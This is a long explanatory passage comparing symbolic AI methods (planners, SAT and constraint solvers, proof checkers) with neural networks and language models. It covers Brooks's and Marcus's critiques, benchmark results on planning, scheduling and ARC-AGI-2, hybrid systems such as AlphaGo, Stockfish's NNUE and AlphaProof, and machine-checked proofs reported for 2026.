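Brooks also called it "sleight of hand" to ignore the work of labelling millions of pictures. Labels now matter less, because vision models such as DINOv2 learn without any (*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). People still add knowledge when they choose training data. The 2012 network trained on up to 2,048 shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, because its makers knew that a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Mirroring would hurt a program learning to read, because it turns "b" into "d".

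Brooks's third criticism concerned network design. He wrote that most problems needed their own network, and he feared that each new network would need its own chip. This has turned out largely wrong. People designed the transformer, but it works for text, speech and pictures with modest changes, and the same kinds of chip run nearly all of these models. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a similar shift in vision from specialised models to general ones that many applications share.

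He was more accurate about cost. He predicted that training would become too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, and at the frontier it has, though many smaller groups adapt models that others have trained, and 74 of the 86 speech recognisers on the March 2026 leaderboard were open-source. He also pointed out that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing. Training runs kept growing anyway because companies bought far more chips. Sutton's forecast therefore held up better than his explanation for it, which relied on computation getting cheaper.

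TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) objects that Sutton wants to create a problem-solver from nothing instead of solving problems directly. The disagreement is partly about aims. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and someone who needs a working system next year may reasonably want that help.

### What the citation maps show

In *Neurons spike back* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tried to measure the contest between the two camps. In February 2018 they collected 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" from Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They took the 100 most cited authors and linked those who were often cited together. A program that finds densely linked authors then divided them into two groups.

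One group centres on Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton. The other includes McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, but also Dreyfus and Brooks, who spent years criticising symbolic AI. The map therefore shows which authors appear in the same discussions, whether or not they agree.

To build a timeline, the researchers used keywords to collect 106,278 "connectionist" publications and 65,522 "symbolic" ones, then compared how many from each collection received citations in each period. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s until connectionist work overtook it in the mid-1990s, so the change in academic influence began long before the 2012 ImageNet result. The keywords are somewhat imprecise, since the symbolic list includes words like "minimax" that statisticians also use.

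The map is also a poor guide to which methods deep learning beat in 2012. Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented the support vector machine, is in its connectionist group, but several of the losing ImageNet entries that year used support vector machines.

Cardon and colleagues mainly argue that a group the founders of AI had pushed aside came back and changed what "AI" means. Older machines calculate results from a program and data that people supply, while newer ones take data and the desired results and produce the program. Cardon and colleagues trace the newer approach to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in the 1940s and 1950s, from which the founders of AI had deliberately separated themselves.

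The sizes of the collections partly support this. Even if every paper that mentions "artificial intelligence" were connectionist, at least 74% of the connectionist papers would not use the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. But the same calculation gives at least 58% for the symbolic papers, so many papers on both sides avoided the label.

The researchers go further and deny that the change came from one scientific model being more valid than another. This is hard to believe for vision, where neural networks outperformed rival methods on the same tests. Their three interviews were also all with French researchers who had taken part in the revival of neural networks. Still, one interviewee made a useful distinction when he said that the vision specialists who lost in 2012 didn't necessarily do formal logic, but did believe that a designer should understand and be able to explain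 each part of a system.

### Money, prizes and the complaint of caricature

Companies reacted within months of the ImageNet result. In March 2013 Google bought a tiny company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had just founded, mainly because it wanted to hire them. Facebook recruited LeCun that December to run a new AI laboratory. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. These figures cover all of AI, so they don't measure how many people left symbolic research.

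Prizes came more slowly. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon had won the Turing Award by 1975, but Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio did not win it until the 2018 award. Sutton shared the 2024 award, and Hinton shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. Some public money still went to explicit reasoning. In 2018 DARPA announced a programme of more than $2 billion whose goals included machines that could reason about context and explain their results.

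The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in a 2022 article that leading connectionists had become hostile to symbols. He recalled a 2015 talk in which Hinton compared symbols to the aether, which physicists once wrongly thought carried light. Marcus also argued in the article that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but later progress has counted against that forecast.

His complaint about symbols is more reasonable. Popular accounts often reduce symbolic AI to brittle if-then rules, which describes many expert systems but leaves out search, planning, theorem proving and programs that learn readable rules from data. The runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition, like the winning neural network, was a classifier trained on labelled photographs, yet these accounts tend to present 2012 as the year neural networks defeated symbolic AI.

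## Symbolic solvers and language models tested on the same tasks, 2022–2026

Deep learning became the main approach to vision and speech, where nobody could write down the rules precisely. Planning, logic and scheduling have precise rules, and symbolic programs have long been strongest there. Since 2022 researchers have tested both language models and *solvers* on such problems. A solver is a general program that takes a formally stated problem and searches for a solution or for a proof that none exists.

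### A delivery task in planning notation

Planning researchers write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a descendant of the STRIPS notation. Suppose a van has to take a parcel from Paris to London. One part of the description defines the actions, including this one:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (van ?v) (at ?v ?from) (road ?from ?to))
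  :effect (and (at ?v ?to) (not (at ?v ?from))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and "not" marks a fact that the action deletes. The other part gives the starting facts and the goal:

```
(:init (van van1) (at van1 paris) (at parcel1 paris) (road paris london))
(:goal (at parcel1 london))
```

With similar definitions of "load" and "unload", the plan is to load the parcel, drive to London and unload it.

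A classical planner searches for such a sequence. LAMA, which researchers often use as a baseline, guides its search partly by *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "The parcel is in the van" is a landmark here. LAMA gives priority to states with fewer landmarks left to reach.

Replacing "drive" with "kzt" and "road" with "mol" throughout a problem doesn't change a planner's search. But language models are trained on a lot of text about vans and roads, so researchers scramble the names to find out how much the models depend on that knowledge.

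### The early verdict, now out of date

The best-known early test was PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its Blocksworld problems, which involve restacking blocks on a table, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. GPT-4 solved about a third of them, and almost none when the names were disguised. In 2024 several of the same researchers published a position paper whose title began "LLMs can't plan".

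That was a fair description of models at the time. Later that year, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved nearly all the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of the disguised ones.

### Language models and planners on 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models could not have seen the tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

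Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Besides LAMA, they included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5, scrambled names |
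|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
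| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **245** | **205** | **231** | **152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any single planner, and GPT-5 did about as well as the planner LAMA. Among earlier models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved only 20.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small, though. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with real ones. Scrambling shouldn't help, so its score can probably vary by several tasks by chance. The planners also have different strengths. The best planner scores in each domain add up to 253, so running all three planners on every task would solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini solved. Running Gemini as well would raise the total to at least 282.

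Planners were clearly ahead in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. In Sokoban, a single bad push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall, so systematic search with backtracking helps. Gemini did best in domains whose plans repeat the same few actions. In Spanner, for example, a worker can walk only one way along a corridor towards a gate, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts there. A person reading the task would pick up every spanner on the way. Many planners, including LAMA, estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that no action makes a true fact false. Each spanner can tighten only one nut, but under that assumption it is never used up. One spanner then seems to be enough for all the nuts, so the estimate doesn't rise when the worker walks past the others.

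With scrambled names, Gemini solved 231 tasks, down from 245, and GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, and it may have used memorised strategies for them. It never recognised the other four domains. Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four, so recognition can't be the main reason its total fell so little.

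The planners typically took seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1, another of the language models tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Planners also produce only valid plans, and one that searches exhaustively will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. A checker like VAL can filter out a language model's invalid plans, but the model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists.

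The test accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding a shortest plan is harder, because the program has to rule out every shorter one, as A* does when its estimates are never too high. Corrêa and colleagues consider the planners' advantage at finding shortest plans decisive, and they know of no purely generative method that guarantees one. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so language models would probably score higher on the 360 tasks today.

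### Two planning abilities

Smaller models seem to do much worse on one part of planning than on the rest. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. These included questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and questions about the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a fact could ever become true or which facts are landmarks.

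The researchers then fitted statistical models like those examiners use to estimate students' abilities. The one they preferred includes two abilities and multiplies the chances of success on each. If a model being tested has a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second, it answers correctly 18% of the time. Raising the first to 99% increases that only to 19.8%, because strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

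The first ability, which the researchers call operational reasoning, improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but the second, structural enumeration, hardly did. Letting the models record visited states and dead ends in files didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models where this set-up worked. Planners routinely calculate reachable facts and landmarks, so they are strong where these models are weak. The much larger models that Corrêa and colleagues tested may not share this weakness.

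### How a satisfiability solver works

Many planning and scheduling problems can be translated into *satisfiability*, or SAT. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a whole logical formula true. Here is a small Saturday rota, where A means that Ann works, B that Ben does, and so on for Cara, Dan and Eve:

1. ¬A ∨ ¬C ∨ D: if Ann and Cara both work, so does Dan.
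2. ¬C ∨ E: if Cara works, so does Eve.
3. ¬A ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬E: Ann, Dan and Eve can't all work.
4. B ∨ C: Ben or Cara works.

Modern solvers use a method called *conflict-driven clause learning*, which goes like this:

- **Decision.** Nothing is certain yet, so the solver guesses that Ann works, then that Ben does, then that Cara does.
- **Propagation.** Clause 1 now has only one way left to be true, so Dan must work. Clause 2 forces Eve to work too.
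- **Conflict.** Ann, Dan and Eve are all working, which breaks clause 3.
- **Learned clause.** The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Combining clauses 3 and 2 cancels E and leaves ¬A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D. Combining that with clause 1 cancels D and leaves ¬A ∨ ¬C, so Ann and Cara can't both work.
- **Backjump.** The solver returns to its guess about Ann and drops the one about Ben, who had nothing to do with the conflict. The learned clause now rules out Cara, and clause 4 brings Ben back in. Dan and Eve can stay at home, which completes the rota.

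Each cancellation applies Robinson's resolution rule. The learned clause follows logically from the original four, so this kind of learning involves no data. In a rota for hundreds of people, ¬A ∨ ¬C would rule out every combination that includes both Ann and Cara, a quarter of the total.

If the rota is impossible, the solver eventually reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any guess. Its learned clauses then form a proof that a separate program can check. In the worst case these solvers still need exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method does, but the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026.

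### Language models on satisfiability

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, gave 12 language models random formulas with three literals per clause and checked the answers with the solver MiniSat. Most of the models tended to answer "satisfiable" whatever the formula. This made many of them appear to do well on formulas with few clauses for their number of variables, because almost all such formulas are satisfiable.

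The researchers therefore made matched pairs of formulas. They started with an unsatisfiable formula and changed it slightly, such as by removing a "not" or deleting a clause, to make it satisfiable. A model gets credit only if it classifies both formulas correctly, so one that always gives the same answer scores zero instead of 50%.

GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables, while models without special training in reasoning typically got less than 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, and only about a fifth of its runs finished. Because 35% is more than the share that finished, it must exclude the runs that timed out, so the success rate across all runs was lower. MiniSat solves random formulas of this size in a fraction of a second.

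GPT-5 did much better, even with 50 variables, on formulas with two literals per clause, which a fast exact method can solve, so its trouble comes from the amount of searching rather than the notation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle larger formulas. The test also didn't let the models run a solver, which is the obvious remedy.

### Constraint solvers

Satisfiability solvers work with variables that are either true or false, which makes times and quantities awkward to express. In *constraint programming*, a person lists the variables, the values each can take and the allowed combinations. Gene Freuder, a pioneer of the field, gives Sudoku as an example in *Thinking big*, an interview with Scallan (2026). He also mentions hearing that French railways scheduled their locomotives this way.

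Suppose one machine has to do two jobs in a five-hour shift. Job P takes three hours. Job Q takes two, but its material doesn't arrive until hour 2. So P can start at hour 0, 1 or 2, and Q at hour 2 or 3. If Q went first, it would finish at hour 4 at the earliest and P at hour 7, which is too late, so P must go first. P can't finish before hour 3, so Q has to start at hour 3 and P at hour 0. A solver can find this schedule just by removing impossible start times. In larger problems it also has to try values and backtrack when they fail, as a satisfiability solver does.

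To prove that this schedule is the shortest, the solver checks whether any schedule fits in a four-hour shift. None does, because P followed by Q takes five hours and Q followed by P takes seven.

The guarantee covers only the problem as stated. If the description omits when Q's material arrives, the solver may schedule Q first, at hour 0, and still correctly report that no schedule is shorter. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), language models are most accurate on structured optimisation problems when they write the formal description and pass it to a solver, and the main difficulty is getting that description right.

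### Language models on scheduling and allocation

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find solutions themselves, without a solver. It gave six models 200 problems in ordinary English, with one attempt at each. It then compared their answers with those of Gurobi, a commercial solver that can prove that no better solution exists. An answer was *feasible* if it broke none of the constraints and *optimal* if its value was also within 0.1% of Gurobi's.

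The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, gave feasible answers to 65.0% of the problems and optimal ones to 30.5%. These are its results in some of the ten subjects:

| Subject | Feasible | Optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what a factory makes | 95% | 90% |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 95% | 70% |
| Assigning employees to shifts | 85% | 55% |
| Choosing where to open facilities | 100% | 0% |
| Planning vehicle routes | 65% | 0% |
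| Planning projects | 5% | 0% |
| Dividing crew members' hours among tasks | 0% | 0% |

When the models did satisfy all the constraints, their answers averaged 89–96% of the optimal value. The crew problems were the hardest because the limits on workload, qualifications and coverage interact, so fixing one violation tends to cause another. Gurobi's score is 100% because the researchers discarded any problem that it couldn't solve to a proven optimum, so the test measures how far the models were from a solver on problems that suit solvers.

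A language model can also write a program that does the searching. *FrontierOR* (May 2026) tested this on large, realistic problems. The best model that wrote its program in a single attempt reached only 39% on a measure combining solution quality and speed relative to Gurobi. Most programs ran, but as the problems grew, they had trouble producing schedules and allocations that satisfied the constraints.

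Programs do far better when language models spend several hours writing, testing and revising them. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, gave Claude models unsolved scheduling problems and only open-source tools. In the autonomous runs, each agent had five hours to write, run and improve its own code. In other runs, the researchers supplied goals, feedback and published papers but wrote no solver code. An independent program checked every schedule.

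In one scheduling problem, 100 jobs must each pass through 1,000 machines, and the aim is to finish them all as early as possible. No schedule can finish before time 522,298, and the best previously known finished at 533,080, which is 2.1% above that lower bound. A solver written by an AI agent reached 525,515, or 0.6% above it. The researchers then ran the same solver, unchanged, on all ten problems in this family, and ran commercial solvers on the same computer for the same time. The agent's solver produced schedules 0.0–1.8% above the lower bounds, compared with 2.6–5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4–4.4% for Hexaly.

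The agents also wrote a *tabu search*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a schedule without undoing recent ones. It improved the best known schedules for 11 of 32 open problems in which each operation can be done on one of several machines. When two robots had to carry the jobs between machines, an agent-written solver improved the best known results on seven of ten problems. It did worse than CP Optimizer on another set, where processing took much longer than transport. Four published results for the robot problems were impossible because they fell below the researchers' new lower bounds.

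The language model wrote programs that solve the problems by heuristic search, and the agents used an open-source constraint solver for subproblems and lower bounds, so the result is not simply a defeat for symbolic methods. The agents could also tailor their code to one family of problems, while the commercial solvers are general products. Such tailoring used to take an expert weeks or months, so the agents still pose a serious challenge to the commercial solvers.

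### ARC-AGI-2, where the rule is missing

The tests above all provide the rules of the problem, but ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, provides only examples. Each puzzle has two to six pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, built from concepts that nearly everybody knows, such as movement and counting.

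In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger wanted to see how far a program could get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It keeps the more promising candidates, modifies them and tries again. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search.

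For example, suppose the row 3 0 0 becomes 0 0 3 and the row 5 7 0 becomes 0 7 5. "Move everything two places right" explains the first pair but not the second. A list of both answers covers both pairs, but it is long and can't be applied to a new row. "Reverse the row" is short, explains both pairs and can be applied to any row, so it is the best of the three.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public test puzzles (13.33%). It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. A person can read all of its reasoning.

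Language models score far higher. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The model's output costs $40 per million tokens (words or parts of words), according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A single output token therefore costs $0.00004, which is more than AlexNot spends on a whole puzzle.

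The scores come from different sets of puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes three test sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can see the public set, including the people who write a program's pattern-matchers. Scores on the semi-private set appear on ARC Prize's own leaderboard and on the live contest leaderboard at Kaggle, a website for programming contests. The private set determines who wins the contest. All three contain only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts, so they should be roughly comparable, but a difference of a few points between scores on different sets means little.

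| System | How it works | Score | Test set | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | search for short programs | 13.33% | public | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | neural network that also trains on each puzzle's examples | 24.03% | private | about $0.20 per puzzle |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | both | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard | contest hardware |
| Frieder's agents | language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% | Kaggle leaderboard | four graphics processors for 12 hours |
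| Fields Model, 2026 winner | contest entry, runs offline | 91.25% | private | contest hardware |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | language model | 95.8% | ARC Prize leaderboard | $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output |

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the third-placed entry in the 2025 contest scored 12.64%. AlexNot scored slightly higher and, by ARC Prize's figures, cost less than a five-thousandth as much per puzzle.

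Case and Danger take the 31.53% as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. That is plausible, because AlexNot is fast enough to leave the network nearly all of the contest's time. But NVARC's 24.03% comes from a different set, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure AlexNot's contribution. The result also looks modest beside the 2026 entries. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private set, and that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

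AlexNot's low score is another example of the combinatorial explosion, since many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine two or more rules, which requires longer programs. A language model has been trained on so many patterns and programs that it can often start with a good guess.

Some of the best systems then use explicit programs to test the guess. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that each write and run a program for the puzzle's rule, and another agent that inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test made of small games with unstated rules, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote a compact symbolic description of each game. Marcus, who had argued for symbolic models of the world for years, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but added that nobody outside OpenAI knows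 much about how the system works.

### The results side by side

| Task | Leader | Margin | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding any valid plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 of 360 tasks, against 234 for the best single planner | far higher than a planner's, which is usually seconds on one core | none, but a checker can reject invalid plans |
| Finding a shortest plan | classical planners | decisive, according to Corrêa and colleagues | more searching than for any valid plan | proof that no shorter plan exists |
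| Satisfiability of random formulas | MiniSat | GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables and at most 35% with 50 | a fraction of a second; most GPT-5 runs timed out at 50 variables | a solution, or proof that there is none |
| Scheduling and allocation described in English | Gurobi | 100% optimal by design, against 30.5% for GPT-5.2-pro | commercial licence, plus someone to formalise the problem | proof that no better solution exists |
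| Very large job-shop schedules | solvers written by Claude agents | 0.0–1.8% above the lower bound, against 2.4–5.8% for two commercial solvers | hours of agent time to write, then ordinary computing | none from the search itself; a separate lower bound limits the possible error |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8%, against 13.33% for AlexNot on a different set | $40 per million output tokens, against $0.000035 per puzzle | none for either; AlexNot's rule is readable |

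## Systems that join learned models to search, solvers and proof checkers, 1997–2026

Some of the best entries in those tests used both approaches, with a language model writing a program that did the searching. Game programmers had been combining the two for much longer. Samuel's checkers program learned to score positions and used the scores in its search. Later programs kept that structure but changed how they searched and where the scores came from.

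### Games: Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Stockfish

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. It used alpha-beta pruning on 480 special chips and examined about 126 million positions a second. To score a position, it added up the values of roughly 8,000 features, such as a rook on a file with no pawns in its way. The team set most of these values by hand, with help from a grandmaster.

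This approach didn't work for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good scoring formula. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) learned one instead. Its *policy network* gives each move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it predicted the player's move 57% of the time. Its *value network* estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on games that AlphaGo played against itself.

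AlphaGo's tree search uses both networks. To decide which move to explore next, it calculates

priority = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability from the policy network, N is how often the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries and c is a constant. Here is a small example with c = 1 and T = 16, where Q is a chance of winning:

| Move | P | N | Q | Priority |
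|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 |

Move A has the highest average value (Q), but the search has hardly tried B, so it explores B. It follows the most likely replies until it reaches a new position, where the value network estimates the position's value. The search also plays the game out from there with a simpler, faster policy, and averages the two results. If that average is 0.80, B's Q rises to 0.56. After thousands of such steps, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most.

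AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. People still supplied the rules and the search procedure.

DeepMind then applied the same design to chess with AlphaZero. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading open-source program with a hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

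Stockfish's developers didn't copy AlphaZero's search. In 2020 they kept alpha-beta and added a small neural network called NNUE, which Yu Nasu had invented for shogi (Japanese chess). An ordinary network would have slowed the search down too much. NNUE is fast because most moves change very little of its input. Each input stands for one piece on one square, combined with the position of a king, and has 256 weights leading to the next layer. With 30 pieces besides the kings, calculating that layer from scratch takes 7,680 additions. When a knight moves, the program can subtract the 256 weights for its old square and add those for its new one, which takes 512 operations. (It does this once from each player's side, and has to start again for one side when that side's king moves.)

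In 60,000 fast test games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the version of Stockfish with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. That is a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead predicts a score of 64%. The first networks had learned from scores that Stockfish's search, using the hand-written evaluation, gave to millions of positions. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation completely in 2024.

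### Proposing and checking steps in mathematics

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) divides the work in a similar way. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a diagram. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests adding a point or line, and the engine tries again.

Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. To prove that the angles at B and C are equal, the model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles match. The model makes the suggestion that a mathematician would call creative, but a bad suggestion can't produce a false proof. These are DeepMind's results on 30 olympiad problems:

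| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing proofs alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with the trained language model | 25 |

Most mathematics doesn't come with such a convenient engine, so researchers use a *proof checker*, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. The best known is Lean. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). This Lean proof establishes that the sum of two even numbers is even:

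```
theorem even_sum (a b : Int) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k)
    (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) : ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that if a is twice some number and b is twice some number, then so is a + b. The next two lines name those numbers k and m. The last line gives k + m as half of a + b, and `omega` is a procedure that checks the arithmetic. If a model gave k − m instead, Lean would report an error.

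AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, treats writing such a proof as a game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean. A network suggests promising lines and estimates how much of the proof remains, a tree search explores them, and Lean rejects any line that doesn't follow. The network learned from the proofs it found for millions of formal problems, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the competition problems into Lean first, and some proofs took up to three days.

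### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

Translating existing mathematics into Lean used to take teams of people months or years. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that this changed in the summer of 2026. In early September Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had taken 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

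New results came with formal proofs too. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can "blow up", meaning the speed they give becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reports that the company had the proof certified in Lean. According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

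The largest batch came on 6 October in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that the model had attempted, and found a complete Lean proof for 42% of these results. Quanta puts the share at about a third. OpenAI added some formal proofs later, which may explain the difference. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

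One of the results settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a *unique game*, every object must get a colour from a fixed set, and each rule links two objects so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one object and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules may be broken. According to the conjecture, with enough colours it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, even to tell a game in which nearly all the rules can hold from one in which hardly any can.

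The new theorem matters for approximation problems, such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

The proof passed Lean's check before any person understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for years. Her first reactions, which her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), were that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and is written too poorly for anyone to follow without help from AI.

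In all these cases a learned model found the argument, and usually wrote the Lean version as well. The symbolic part is Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs by fixed rules, with no learning. Mathematicians can use it to confirm that a theorem is true when its proof runs to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the check doesn't show why the theorem is true.

Lean also checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about someone coding the wrong theorem. This is an easy mistake to make. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what its author intended. A person still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is far less work than reading the proof.

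### What the refuted hypothesis means for solvers

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared on 26 October in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT, the form of satisfiability with at most three terms in each clause, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant.

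OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that. Lance Fortnow gives the formula in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a constant, the exponent is

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0, but the decline is very slow. For a million variables, with base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the fraction is still 0.97, so the method would take about 2^970,000 steps. The best earlier methods guarantee about 2^386,000.

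Anthropic independently reached the same result. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, using 14 million output tokens. Both companies formalised their results in Lean. Other researchers soon published simpler proofs, including one that Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

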